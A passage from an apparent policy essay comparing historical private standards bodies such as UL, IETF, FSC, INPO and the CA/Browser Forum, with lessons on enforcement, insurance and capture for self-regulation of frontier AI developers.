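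Many cities later copied UL's standards into their building codes, and in the 1920s Portland and Los Angeles required UL listing for every electrical product sold there. These rules gave UL something like a mandate, but only about thirty years after its first test, when much of the trade already used its label. Private pressure stayed important even where there was a federal rule. In the 1980s, woodstove makers followed UL's safety standard more reliably than a federal labelling rule, probably because building codes and liability insurers called for UL's standard.

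UL also worked to deserve the trust. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and in 1916 only about half passed. Outside reviewers with no commercial interest in a device had to approve the engineers' findings. When a grateful manufacturer gave four engineers thousand-dollar watches, Merrill made him take them back.

Some manufacturers found the inspections useful in themselves. One manufacturer with twelve plants thought UL's visits were unnecessary because his own rules were stricter. UL's inspectors then found that none of his inspectors was rejecting defective goods, and he needed three years to fix everything. An AI developer with good written safety rules could also be failing to enforce them without knowing it.

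Other manufacturers resisted UL's standards or the insurers behind them. Wire makers argued with UL for five years about standards for rubber-covered wire. In December 1911 a maker of fire hose sued the insurers' association, alleging a monopoly, according to a speech by the association's president reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011). UL stopped relying on the insurers' money in 1916 or 1917, but they kept control of its board. In 1943 a federal court noted that insurance company officers held 13 of the 15 trustee seats. It rejected UL's claim to be a charity and described its work as "science for the sake of business". This commercial motive was not necessarily a weakness, because insurers lost money when products caught fire.

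Hoverboards show how much faster acceptance can come when shops and a regulator both press for it. Some of these self-balancing scooters caught fire in late 2015. By the following February, many shops had stopped selling them, according to TIME's *Hoverboards Banned From Target, Amazon, and Other Stores* (2016). Safety marks had made the problem worse. A UL white paper (2016) explains that some marks covered only one component and others were counterfeit.

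UL wrote a standard for the scooter's whole electrical system within months. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission then backed it, warning the industry in a letter that it might treat scooters that failed the standard as a "substantial product hazard", a finding that can lead to a recall (CPSC, 2018). UL's standard was voluntary, but a company that ignored it risked losing both the shops that stocked its scooters and the right to sell them.

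### How the internet's protocols beat the official ones

TCP/IP is the internet's basic set of rules for splitting data into packets and getting them to the right computer. In the 1980s it had an official rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of network standards that ISO had begun developing in the late 1970s. European governments backed OSI, and in 1988 the US government announced that from August 1990 its agencies would have to ask for OSI when they bought networks.

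Official support did influence companies. The computer maker DEC moved its network system to OSI in 1987. The Computer History Museum notes that some government customers had not adopted the older version because it was proprietary. Russell (2013) writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* that if everything had gone to plan, the internet as people know it would never have appeared. But OSI had clearly lost by the mid-1990s, and the US government stopped requiring it in 1995.

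The IETF won acceptance partly because it was easy to take part in. It began in 1986 as a small meeting of researchers with US government funding, but soon let anyone attend. It had no formal membership, and people could do most of the work by email. Standards bodies charged for the OSI texts, but the IETF's documents were free, so a student could read a protocol and start programming it within a day.

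The IETF also wanted proof that a design worked, so from 1992 a protocol could not advance past the first stage of standardisation until at least two independently written programs had used it to communicate. If a draft told each computer to state the length of its message, for example, one programmer might count the address at the top as part of the message and another might not. Their programs would then misread each other's messages, and the group would have to fix the text. OSI's committees often agreed on a long specification before anyone had built it, so mistakes like this could remain for years.

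In 1992 the internet engineer David Clark summed up the IETF's approach as a belief in "rough consensus and running code". Russell's *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) argues that historians credit the internet's pioneers for their technology but often overlook their bureaucratic innovations. AI companies could copy some of these quite cheaply. A convener could publish its drafts for free and refuse to approve a safety test until two laboratories had got similar results from running it on the same model.

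However, TCP/IP had a great deal of government support before the IETF existed. The US Defense Department paid for its design in the 1970s and required computers on ARPANET, its research network, to switch to it on 1 January 1983. It also paid programmers at Berkeley to build TCP/IP into a version of the Unix operating system that many universities used. The National Science Foundation then chose TCP/IP for its national university network, and US agencies helped pay for the IETF's secretariat in its early years.

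*A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message from Andrew Sullivan, a former head of the Internet Society, that complicates the idea that openness won. In Sullivan's reading of another of Russell's books, OSI's process was in an important sense more open than the early work on TCP/IP, whose designers had only one customer, the Defense Department. OSI's designers had to please many countries and companies. The internet's engineers may have been able to work quickly partly because they had settled the basic design before most of the interested parties arrived.

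The Defense Department was the first to make TCP/IP important. After that, people adopted it mostly to reach those who were already connected, and by the mid-1990s this was a stronger reason than the government's purchasing rules. There is no similar reason to adopt AI safety standards.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments failed to agree on a treaty to stop deforestation. Environmental groups, timber traders and others had already been discussing a private alternative for two years, and they founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in Toronto in 1993. In his personal history, *Notes on the early years of FSC*, the organization's first executive director recalls disagreements that led to conflicts "as long lasting as the alliances" (Synnott, 2021).

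The FSC's founders wanted something better than boycotts. FSC US's *Our History* notes that a boycott of tropical timber makes a forest less valuable, so the owner may earn more by clearing it for farmland. A label could instead reward owners who managed their forests well. Independent certifiers inspect a forest against the FSC's rules. Firms that process or trade the wood also need certificates, so that a shop can trace a labelled table back to a certified forest.

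At first, environmental and social groups had three-quarters of the votes in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and businesses had one-quarter. Since 1996 the FSC has divided votes equally among environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber also divides its votes equally between richer and poorer countries.

Suppose 600 companies, 200 environmental groups and 200 social groups belong to the Forest Stewardship Council. If each member had one vote, the companies would have 60% of the votes and could pass anything that needs a simple majority. The council instead divides votes equally among the three groups, so companies have a third however many of them join. This protects the other groups much better than a board on which the regulated companies decide how many seats everyone else gets.

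Seeking agreement across all three chambers can also make the FSC slow, because companies can hold up a rule they dislike. Green Building Advisor's *Greenwashed Timber* reports critics' complaints that this effectively gives industry a veto, and that working groups can take years to agree.

Equal votes made the FSC credible to campaigners but gave forest owners no reason to apply for certification. Campaigners therefore turned to retailers, because a sawmill could ignore the FSC much more easily than its biggest customer. In 1991 the environmental charity WWF formed a group of British companies, including the home improvement chain B&Q, that promised to stop buying wood from badly managed forests by 1995. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network led protests against Home Depot, the country's largest home improvement chain. In August 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood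 from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to prefer certified wood.

Timber companies responded with their own labels. The American Forest & Paper Association, their US trade group, adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in 1994. At first, participating companies reported on themselves. European forest owners created another scheme, the PEFC, in 1999, which later became a global umbrella organisation and took in the American programme. PEFC-endorsed schemes now cover considerably more forest than the FSC.

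The rivals gave companies a way to satisfy customers without accepting the FSC's rules. But the competition also changed the rivals. The American programme brought in outside auditors and became independent of the trade group, perhaps because campaigners could compare it with the FSC. A strict AI standard could similarly change companies that never adopted it. It could equally lead them to set up an easier standard, and many customers would not know the difference.

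The FSC's growth has been impressive but limited. FSC's *Highlights 1994* gives over 180 million certified hectares in 2013, while FSC's *Our History*, written about thirty years after its founding, gives over 150 million. Much of the decline came after 2022, when the FSC suspended certification in Russia and Belarus because of the war in Ukraine. The FSC covers less than 4% of the world's roughly 4 billion hectares of forest. Most of the certified area is in Europe and North America, although concern about tropical forests was a major reason for the FSC's founding.

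Evidence on whether certification helps forests is mixed. Zwerts and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, used camera traps to compare seven FSC-certified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven similar uncertified ones. They recorded mammals about one and a half times as often in the certified areas, and the difference was larger for big animals such as elephants. But in 2018 Blackman and colleagues found no evidence that FSC certification had reduced deforestation in Mexico. Results like these are hard to interpret because certification is cheapest for owners who already manage their forests well, so some certified forests would have been healthier than uncertified ones anyway.

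| Body | Who made its standards matter | How long acceptance took | Government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Fire insurers, then dealers and cities | About 20 years from the first test to 50 million labels a year | City codes and ordinances, mostly later |
| IETF | The Defense Department, then people who wanted to join the network | 9 years from its first meeting to the end of the US requirement for OSI | Paid for the protocols and required the first users to adopt them |
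| FSC | Large retailers under pressure from campaigners | 6 years from its founding to Home Depot's promise | Some grants, and later a preference for certified wood in public purchasing |

Even six years is a long time for frontier AI, given Hassabis's 18-month warning about open models. The hoverboard standard took only months, but the retailers that stopped selling hoverboards had many other products to sell.

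### Who could apply the pressure in AI

Insurers are the obvious candidates given the precedent of UL, but since they started to act on AI in 2026, they have so far mostly refused to cover it.

The Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the standards organisation ISO, writes policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the clauses apply to systems that create text, images, audio, video or code. The broadest also excludes what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.

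By April at least six major insurers had filed their own AI exclusions with US state regulators, according to *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026). In July a lawyer who works on insurance disputes said insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure" (quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The law firm Fenwick notes that some insurers offer explicit cover for AI, but that exclusions are more common.

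This is a little like 1892, when Chicago's insurers considered refusing to cover the fair, except that they were willing to sell a policy once Merrill had checked the wiring. A general exclusion removes cover from a business even if its AI model has passed every available safety test, just as it does from a business using an untested model. To give an AI safety standard the kind of support fire insurers gave UL, an insurer would have to drop the exclusion, or charge less, for customers whose AI supplier met the standard.

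A few companies are trying this on a small scale. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and offers insurance tied to audits against it. The Intelligence Council also describes two specialist agencies in the Lloyd's of London market that cover risks the larger insurers have dropped. If these companies make money, others will probably copy them.

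This kind of insurance suits everyday failures better than catastrophes. By early 2026, people had filed more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI in the United States, so insurers are beginning to learn what a chatbot's mistakes cost. They have no similar record of losses from a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and those losses could bankrupt them. Insurers of nuclear plants face a similar problem and handle it partly by pooling the risk.

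The exclusions also mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that build it. A hospital that loses its cover might ask its AI supplier to prove that a model is safe or to promise to pay for any harm. A small supplier might have to agree, but a frontier developer with thousands of customers could often refuse.

Large customers have a different weakness: they mainly care about harm to themselves. A bank has good reason to check that a model won't leak its clients' data, but much less reason to check whether it would help a stranger alter a virus. Home Depot's shoppers didn't suffer directly from logging in distant forests either, so campaigners had to make the company care. A similar campaign against big users of AI is possible, but it would need a standard the companies could promise to follow.

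Customers can also push for fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Such a powerful customer could greatly help a safety standard it liked, but a private convener could not count on its support.

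Cloud providers are closer to the shops that stopped selling hoverboards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to many companies' models, and they are few enough that an agreement among them on outside testing would cover much of the market. They could refuse to offer a frontier model until its developer published the results of an independent test. There is little sign that they have done this for dangerous capabilities. Google builds frontier models itself, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so each would risk its own money by refusing. They would find it much easier to demand a certificate from a small developer.

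Investors may become more interested in safety if insurers continue to withdraw. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a small part of claims worth billions, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Investors who expect to pay for accidents have some of the same reasons to want reliable tests as the fire insurers did. But unlike fire insurers, who gained nothing when an untested lamp went on sale sooner, investors also make money when a model is released early.

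## Whether members comply when no regulator can punish them

A company that adopts a private standard may not keep to it, especially when compliance costs money. FINRA can expel a brokerage firm that breaks its rules, but a private AI body would have no comparable power. Three older bodies show how much such power matters. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did very little to members that fell short. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations put pressure on its members' chief executives, while a federal regulator also oversaw them. In the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for website security, the makers of web browsers can destroy another member's business.

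### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

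The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets, as the White House accord also allows. They assessed their own progress every year, and each sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

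King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this gentle approach worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories have had to file with the government since 1987, and their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the facilities.

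King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that requires emergency action, because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

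Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test depends on companies joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. They were cautious about concluding that the programme had made its members worse, and more confident that it hadn't helped them.

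The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. This may be because membership made a company look responsible and turned campaigners' attention to non-members.

The comparison may be unfair to members, who may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start. Emissions are also only part of safety. BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year* reports that, according to the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, members recently had a third consecutive year of record worker safety. But a figure for members alone can't show whether the programme was the cause.

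The association also changed the programme. In 2002, one of its officials responded to the research by saying the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua Study Finds Pollution Problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic looked at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. Accidents are rare, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The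 emissions result is harder to dismiss, because plants pollute continuously.

A likely reason is that the auditors were certifying a management system. A company can have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets and then set easy ones. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, and SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors would too if the standards they audited against were easy to meet.

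### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams, often including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant. The teams watch operators at work, look for recurring problems and give the plant a rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1, the best, to 5.

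The reports are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to be frank with inspectors but stops the public from putting pressure on a bad plant. INPO relies instead on pressure from inside the industry. It presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book and the best-known study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which the chief executives saw how everyone else's plants had scored. An executive whose plant had a low rating had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could turn the public against their own plants.

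Members also had money at stake. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the electricity companies, made access to INPO's reports a condition of cover for at least one of them, Philadelphia Electric. Federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at anyone's plant.

INPO's methods had their hardest test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), writing for the company, sent the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a confidential letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed years of warnings. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found the plant's performance declining and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", visited him privately and sent a team to check on progress. In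 October 1986 the rating improved to 4.

The regulator's warnings did not fix the plant either. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 after a series of operator errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive to express concern.

Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers told management about the operators' behaviour, and when this achieved nothing they told the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had sometimes slept or left the control room area unattended, and on 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). In later interviews, people who had worked there described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

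INPO became more effective after the shutdown. The company blamed the operators, but INPO told the company's board that the underlying problem was a "lethargic and defensive corporate organization". In a January 1988 letter, Pate asked that the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC see his findings. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues and that the company was already making changes. Both the president and the chairman left within months.

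The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine up to then (the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1989). The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after staff found that the company had dealt with the "root causes" (the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). Two years without electricity to sell had probably cost the company far more than the fine.

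Rees thinks INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and that it worked because the companies depended on each other. The Peach Bottom case supports only part of this. INPO identified the problem in the company's management early and was willing to confront the people responsible. But two years of private pressure did not change the company, and INPO's demands had much more influence when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant.

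Mutual dependence can't be the whole explanation, because chemical companies also shared a reputation and Responsible Care still failed. King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, that government regulation limited competition among them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to punish a company that ignored INPO. They count only two cases in which INPO took its own assessment to the NRC.

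The evidence may be biased against INPO, however. The public never heard about it when a chief executive fixed a plant after a bad rating, but Peach Bottom became famous because private pressure had failed there.

### The CA/Browser Forum

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site controls the bank's web address. Companies such as DigiCert issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the issuers it trusts. If an issuer is not on the list, visitors to its customers' websites see a full-page warning. Few businesses would pay for a certificate that scares away visitors, so an issuer that loses the trust of a major browser maker can hardly sell certificates for public websites.

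Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. To pass, a rule needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers', not counting abstentions. The Forum doesn't punish anyone for breaking the rules. Each browser maker decides for itself which issuers to trust, much as fire insurers decided whether to cover buildings that lacked Underwriters Laboratories' approval.

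Being large does not protect an issuer. In 2017 Google decided that Symantec, one of the biggest issuers, had issued certificates carelessly. Symantec called Google's claims "irresponsible" and exaggerated, and complained that Google had singled it out over an incident that involved several issuers, according to eWeek's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL TLS Certificates*. After a long public debate, *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out how the browser would reduce and eventually end its trust in Symantec's systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert that October. DigiCert (2018) says it had to replace all of Symantec's back-end systems and revalidate every customer.

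Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust after 11 November 2024 but continued to accept older ones until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, drawing on public incident reports. Accepting older certificates gave websites time to find another issuer, so most of the harm fell on Entrust, which made the penalty easier to use. Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, set similar cut-off dates later in November, according to DigiCert, a competitor that hoped to win Entrust's customers. Entrust sold its public certificate business in early 2025.

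The browser makers' power also affects what the Forum agrees on. For years its members argued about how long a certificate should last. A certificate shows who controlled a web address on the day it was issued. If the address changes hands, the previous owner may still have a working certificate and be able to impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but require websites to replace their certificates more often.

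Google proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to 398 days in 2017. Robin Alden of Comodo, a certificate issuer, asked whether Google would impose the limit in Chrome however members voted (Alden (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*). The proposal failed badly (CA/Browser Forum (2017), *Ballot 185*), but members soon agreed on 825 days (CA/Browser Forum (2017), *Ballot 193*).

In 2019 every browser maker that voted supported limiting certificate lifetimes to about a year, but most issuers still opposed it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained that Entrust voted no because nobody had produced a full security analysis and customers disliked the idea. Of the customers who responded to a DigiCert survey, 81% opposed the limit and 70% had no automatic way to replace their certificates.

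| Date | Proposal | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser makers: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Cut the limit from 39 months to 398 days | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | Failed |
| March 2017 | Cut it to 825 days | All votes cast were yes | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | Cut it to about a year | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | Add browser makers' own rules to the shared standard | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
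| April 2025 | Cut the limit from 398 days to 47 by March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

The March 2017 figures come from Helme, in *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*.

Apple did not accept the 2019 result. At a meeting in February 2020 it announced that it would enforce a 398-day limit itself from September, and Google supported the move, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava* (2020). Entrust warned in *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) that Safari would reject longer certificates and that Apple might stop trusting the issuer. No issuer could realistically sell certificates that didn't work on iPhones. That July the Forum voted in *Ballot SC031* (2020) to bring the browser makers' separate rules into the shared standard, so the issuers approved rules they already had to follow.

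In 2025 no certificate issuer voted against limiting certificate lifetimes to 47 days (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Apple proposed the limit, and Sectigo, formerly Comodo, was among its endorsers. GoDaddy and GlobalSign, which had voted against shortening lifetimes in both 2017 and 2019, voted yes.

The issuers may have had good reason to change their minds, since the new limit phases in over several years, giving websites time to automate. But they had also learned that a browser maker could impose a limit they had rejected, so the vote is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded them. The first cut has already happened. The issuer SSL.com has limited its certificates to 198 days since March 2026, according to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

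### Which conditions hold for frontier developers

King later concluded that successful self-regulation usually depends on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and on clear, impartial checks of whether members comply (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*). The nuclear and web security cases suggest further conditions.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | CA/Browser Forum | Frontier developers |
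|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can tell who has fallen short | Only through emissions data that the law required | INPO's inspectors can, but the public can't | Yes, to a large extent | Only as far as companies allow |
| Falling short is expensive | No | Yes, mostly because of the NRC | Yes | Not yet |
| Someone can punish a member without losing much | No | Yes, the NRC | Yes, browser makers | Possibly large customers |
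| Members don't gain from each other's failures | Partly | Mostly | No, issuers win each other's customers | No |
| There are few members | No, at least 130 | Yes, a few dozen | Yes, a few dozen | Yes, about six |

Frontier developers clearly meet only the last condition. They have so few chief executives that a private meeting to compare safety ratings would be easy to arrange, and it might be quite uncomfortable for the one whose company ranked last. But a small group depends heavily on each member, and SAFA might hesitate to punish one of its three founders if that founder could leave and take away a third of the funding.

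Outsiders would find it harder to check an AI company than a certificate issuer. Anyone who visits a website can inspect its certificate, but only the developer can see how an unreleased model behaves or whether staff ignored a worrying test result. An AI body would need inspectors with access to a company's staff, internal models and records, as INPO has at nuclear plants. At Peach Bottom, people who worked at the plant every day reported the sleeping operators, which suggests that periodic inspections would still miss some things. SAFA would therefore also need a safe way for developers' employees to contact it.

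The hardest condition to meet is having a powerful outsider that can punish a developer without losing much itself. Google lost very little by rejecting Entrust's certificates, because websites could buy almost identical ones elsewhere. A cloud provider that dropped a leading AI model could lose customers to a rival that still offered it. Cloud providers could soften the penalty as Chrome did, by refusing only a developer's new models and letting customers keep using the old ones. Even then, they would probably need to act together, and competition law might make that risky.

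Competition also makes AI companies less dependent on one another than Rees found nuclear operators to be. In the 1980s most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so other companies could not take Philadelphia Electric's customers when Peach Bottom closed. If an AI company has to withdraw a model, its customers can switch to a competitor within days. A serious accident could still hurt every developer by leading to strict new laws, which gives them some reason to police each other, but each would prefer its rivals to bear the cost of preventing accidents.

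SAFA's members could copy one of INPO's last resorts by agreeing in advance that if a company ignores repeated warnings, SAFA will report it to its board, its insurers and CAISI. The board might well act, as Philadelphia Electric's eventually did. But CAISI, unlike the NRC, cannot order a company to stop. Other parts of the government can, as Anthropic found in June 2026, so a report might still worry a developer. It would also worry the other members, who couldn't be sure that officials would act only against the company SAFA reported.

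## Whether dominant firms capture the process, and what competition law allows

A body strong enough to punish one AI developer could also be useful to that developer's rivals. Companies in older industries have used standards organisations against competitors, and three cases are unusually well documented. McDonnell & Miller, a maker of boiler parts, did so with a single letter, and steel companies paid for voters. The Microsoft case, in which its supporters joined committees shortly before voting, is more disputed.

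### One letter about a boiler part

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers, which 46 US states had adopted by 1982. Heating boilers must have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, so that bubbling water wouldn't keep shutting off the boiler.

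In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, one of McDonnell & Miller's customers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller vice-president John James was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues then met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and McDonnell & Miller sent it under another executive's name.

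ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He avoided showing his reply to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on the society's stationery.

Hardin wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" of the water staying at a safe level. This was misleading, because whether the water stays at a safe level depends on where the device sits. If the water falls one centimetre during the delay and the device is three centimetres above the minimum level, the fuel still stops in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

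Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer, and demanded a correction in March 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee. ASME replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. ASME investigated after a 1974 article in the *Wall Street Journal* and cleared all its officials, without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit for salvage value.

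The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though James and Hardin had not acted for the society's benefit. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps against this kind of abuse, and that it would have little reason to look for abuse if ignorance were a defence. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, over half its annual budget, which an appeals court found excessive. McDonnell & Miller had settled for only $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this unfair to a non-profit that answered at least 20,000 questions a year about its boiler code, and feared it might stop answering them. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

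The letter was also part of a longer strategy. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive credited James with getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and mentioned the company's market share of more than 70%.

An AI standard would need interpreting too. Suppose a standard requires human oversight of AI agents, and a start-up asks whether its automatic monitor, which alerts a person only when something looks wrong, is enough. If an employee of a larger developer answers for the standards body with a quick, informal "no", the start-up could lose its customers before anyone else on the committee has seen the question.

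### Paid voters at a fire-safety meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In the 1970s the code allowed builders to run wires through steel conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed in 1978 that the code allow plastic as well. An expert panel approved the proposal in December 1979, but it also needed a majority vote of the members at NFPA's 1980 annual meeting.

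Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to recruit new NFPA members to vote against plastic conduit. The companies recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 doing so, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 of the recruits, including its own employees and sales agents. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as planned, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which rejected the appeal.

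Indian Head then sued Allied. A jury found that Allied had "subverted" NFPA's process and awarded $3.8 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict because he thought NFPA was much like a legislature, and US law lets companies lobby together for a law even if it would harm their rivals.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) rejected this argument by seven votes to two. NFPA was a private association whose members could profit from restricting competition, and it did not become a legislature because governments routinely adopted its code. Following NFPA's rules was also not enough to protect Allied from liability. The benefits of private standards depend on safeguards against bias, and a standards body can't make its members' conduct lawful by adopting rules without those safeguards.

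The steel companies' safety argument was that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The U.S. Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, written at an earlier stage of the case, explained that giving a standards body accurate technical information about the dangers of a rival's product would generally be lawful. Frontier developers who warn about open-weight models are in a similar position. They may well be right about the danger, but they would also gain if a convener agreed with them, so it matters whether they win by presenting evidence or by gathering votes.

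### Microsoft's document format at ISO

In December 2006 an industry association, Ecma International, submitted Microsoft's OOXML file formats to ISO and IEC under the fast-track procedure, which skips joint drafting. OOXML covers word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and its specification ran to about 6,000 pages. ISO had already published a rival format, the Open Document Format, and ISO's approval of OOXML could help Microsoft win government contracts.

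Interest in the committees rose suddenly. The joint ISO/IEC technology committee had 30 full voting members when the process began and 41 about six months later, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics*. LXer's *P Country Upgrades Continue* reports 48 members in the document formats subcommittee, up from 23 at the end of 2006.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
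| Participating members' votes in favour | 53% | 75% | At least two-thirds |
| All countries' votes against | 26% | 14% | No more than a quarter |
| Result | Failed | Passed | |

In the September ballot on OOXML, 17 participating members voted yes, 15 voted no and the rest abstained. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* reports that of the 11 countries that had recently become participating members, nine voted yes, one no and one abstained. Without them the vote would have been 8 to 14, so they raised the yes share, excluding abstentions, from 36% to 53%. The article raises the suspicion that Microsoft had urged these countries to join, but acknowledges that their motives had to be inferred from how they voted.

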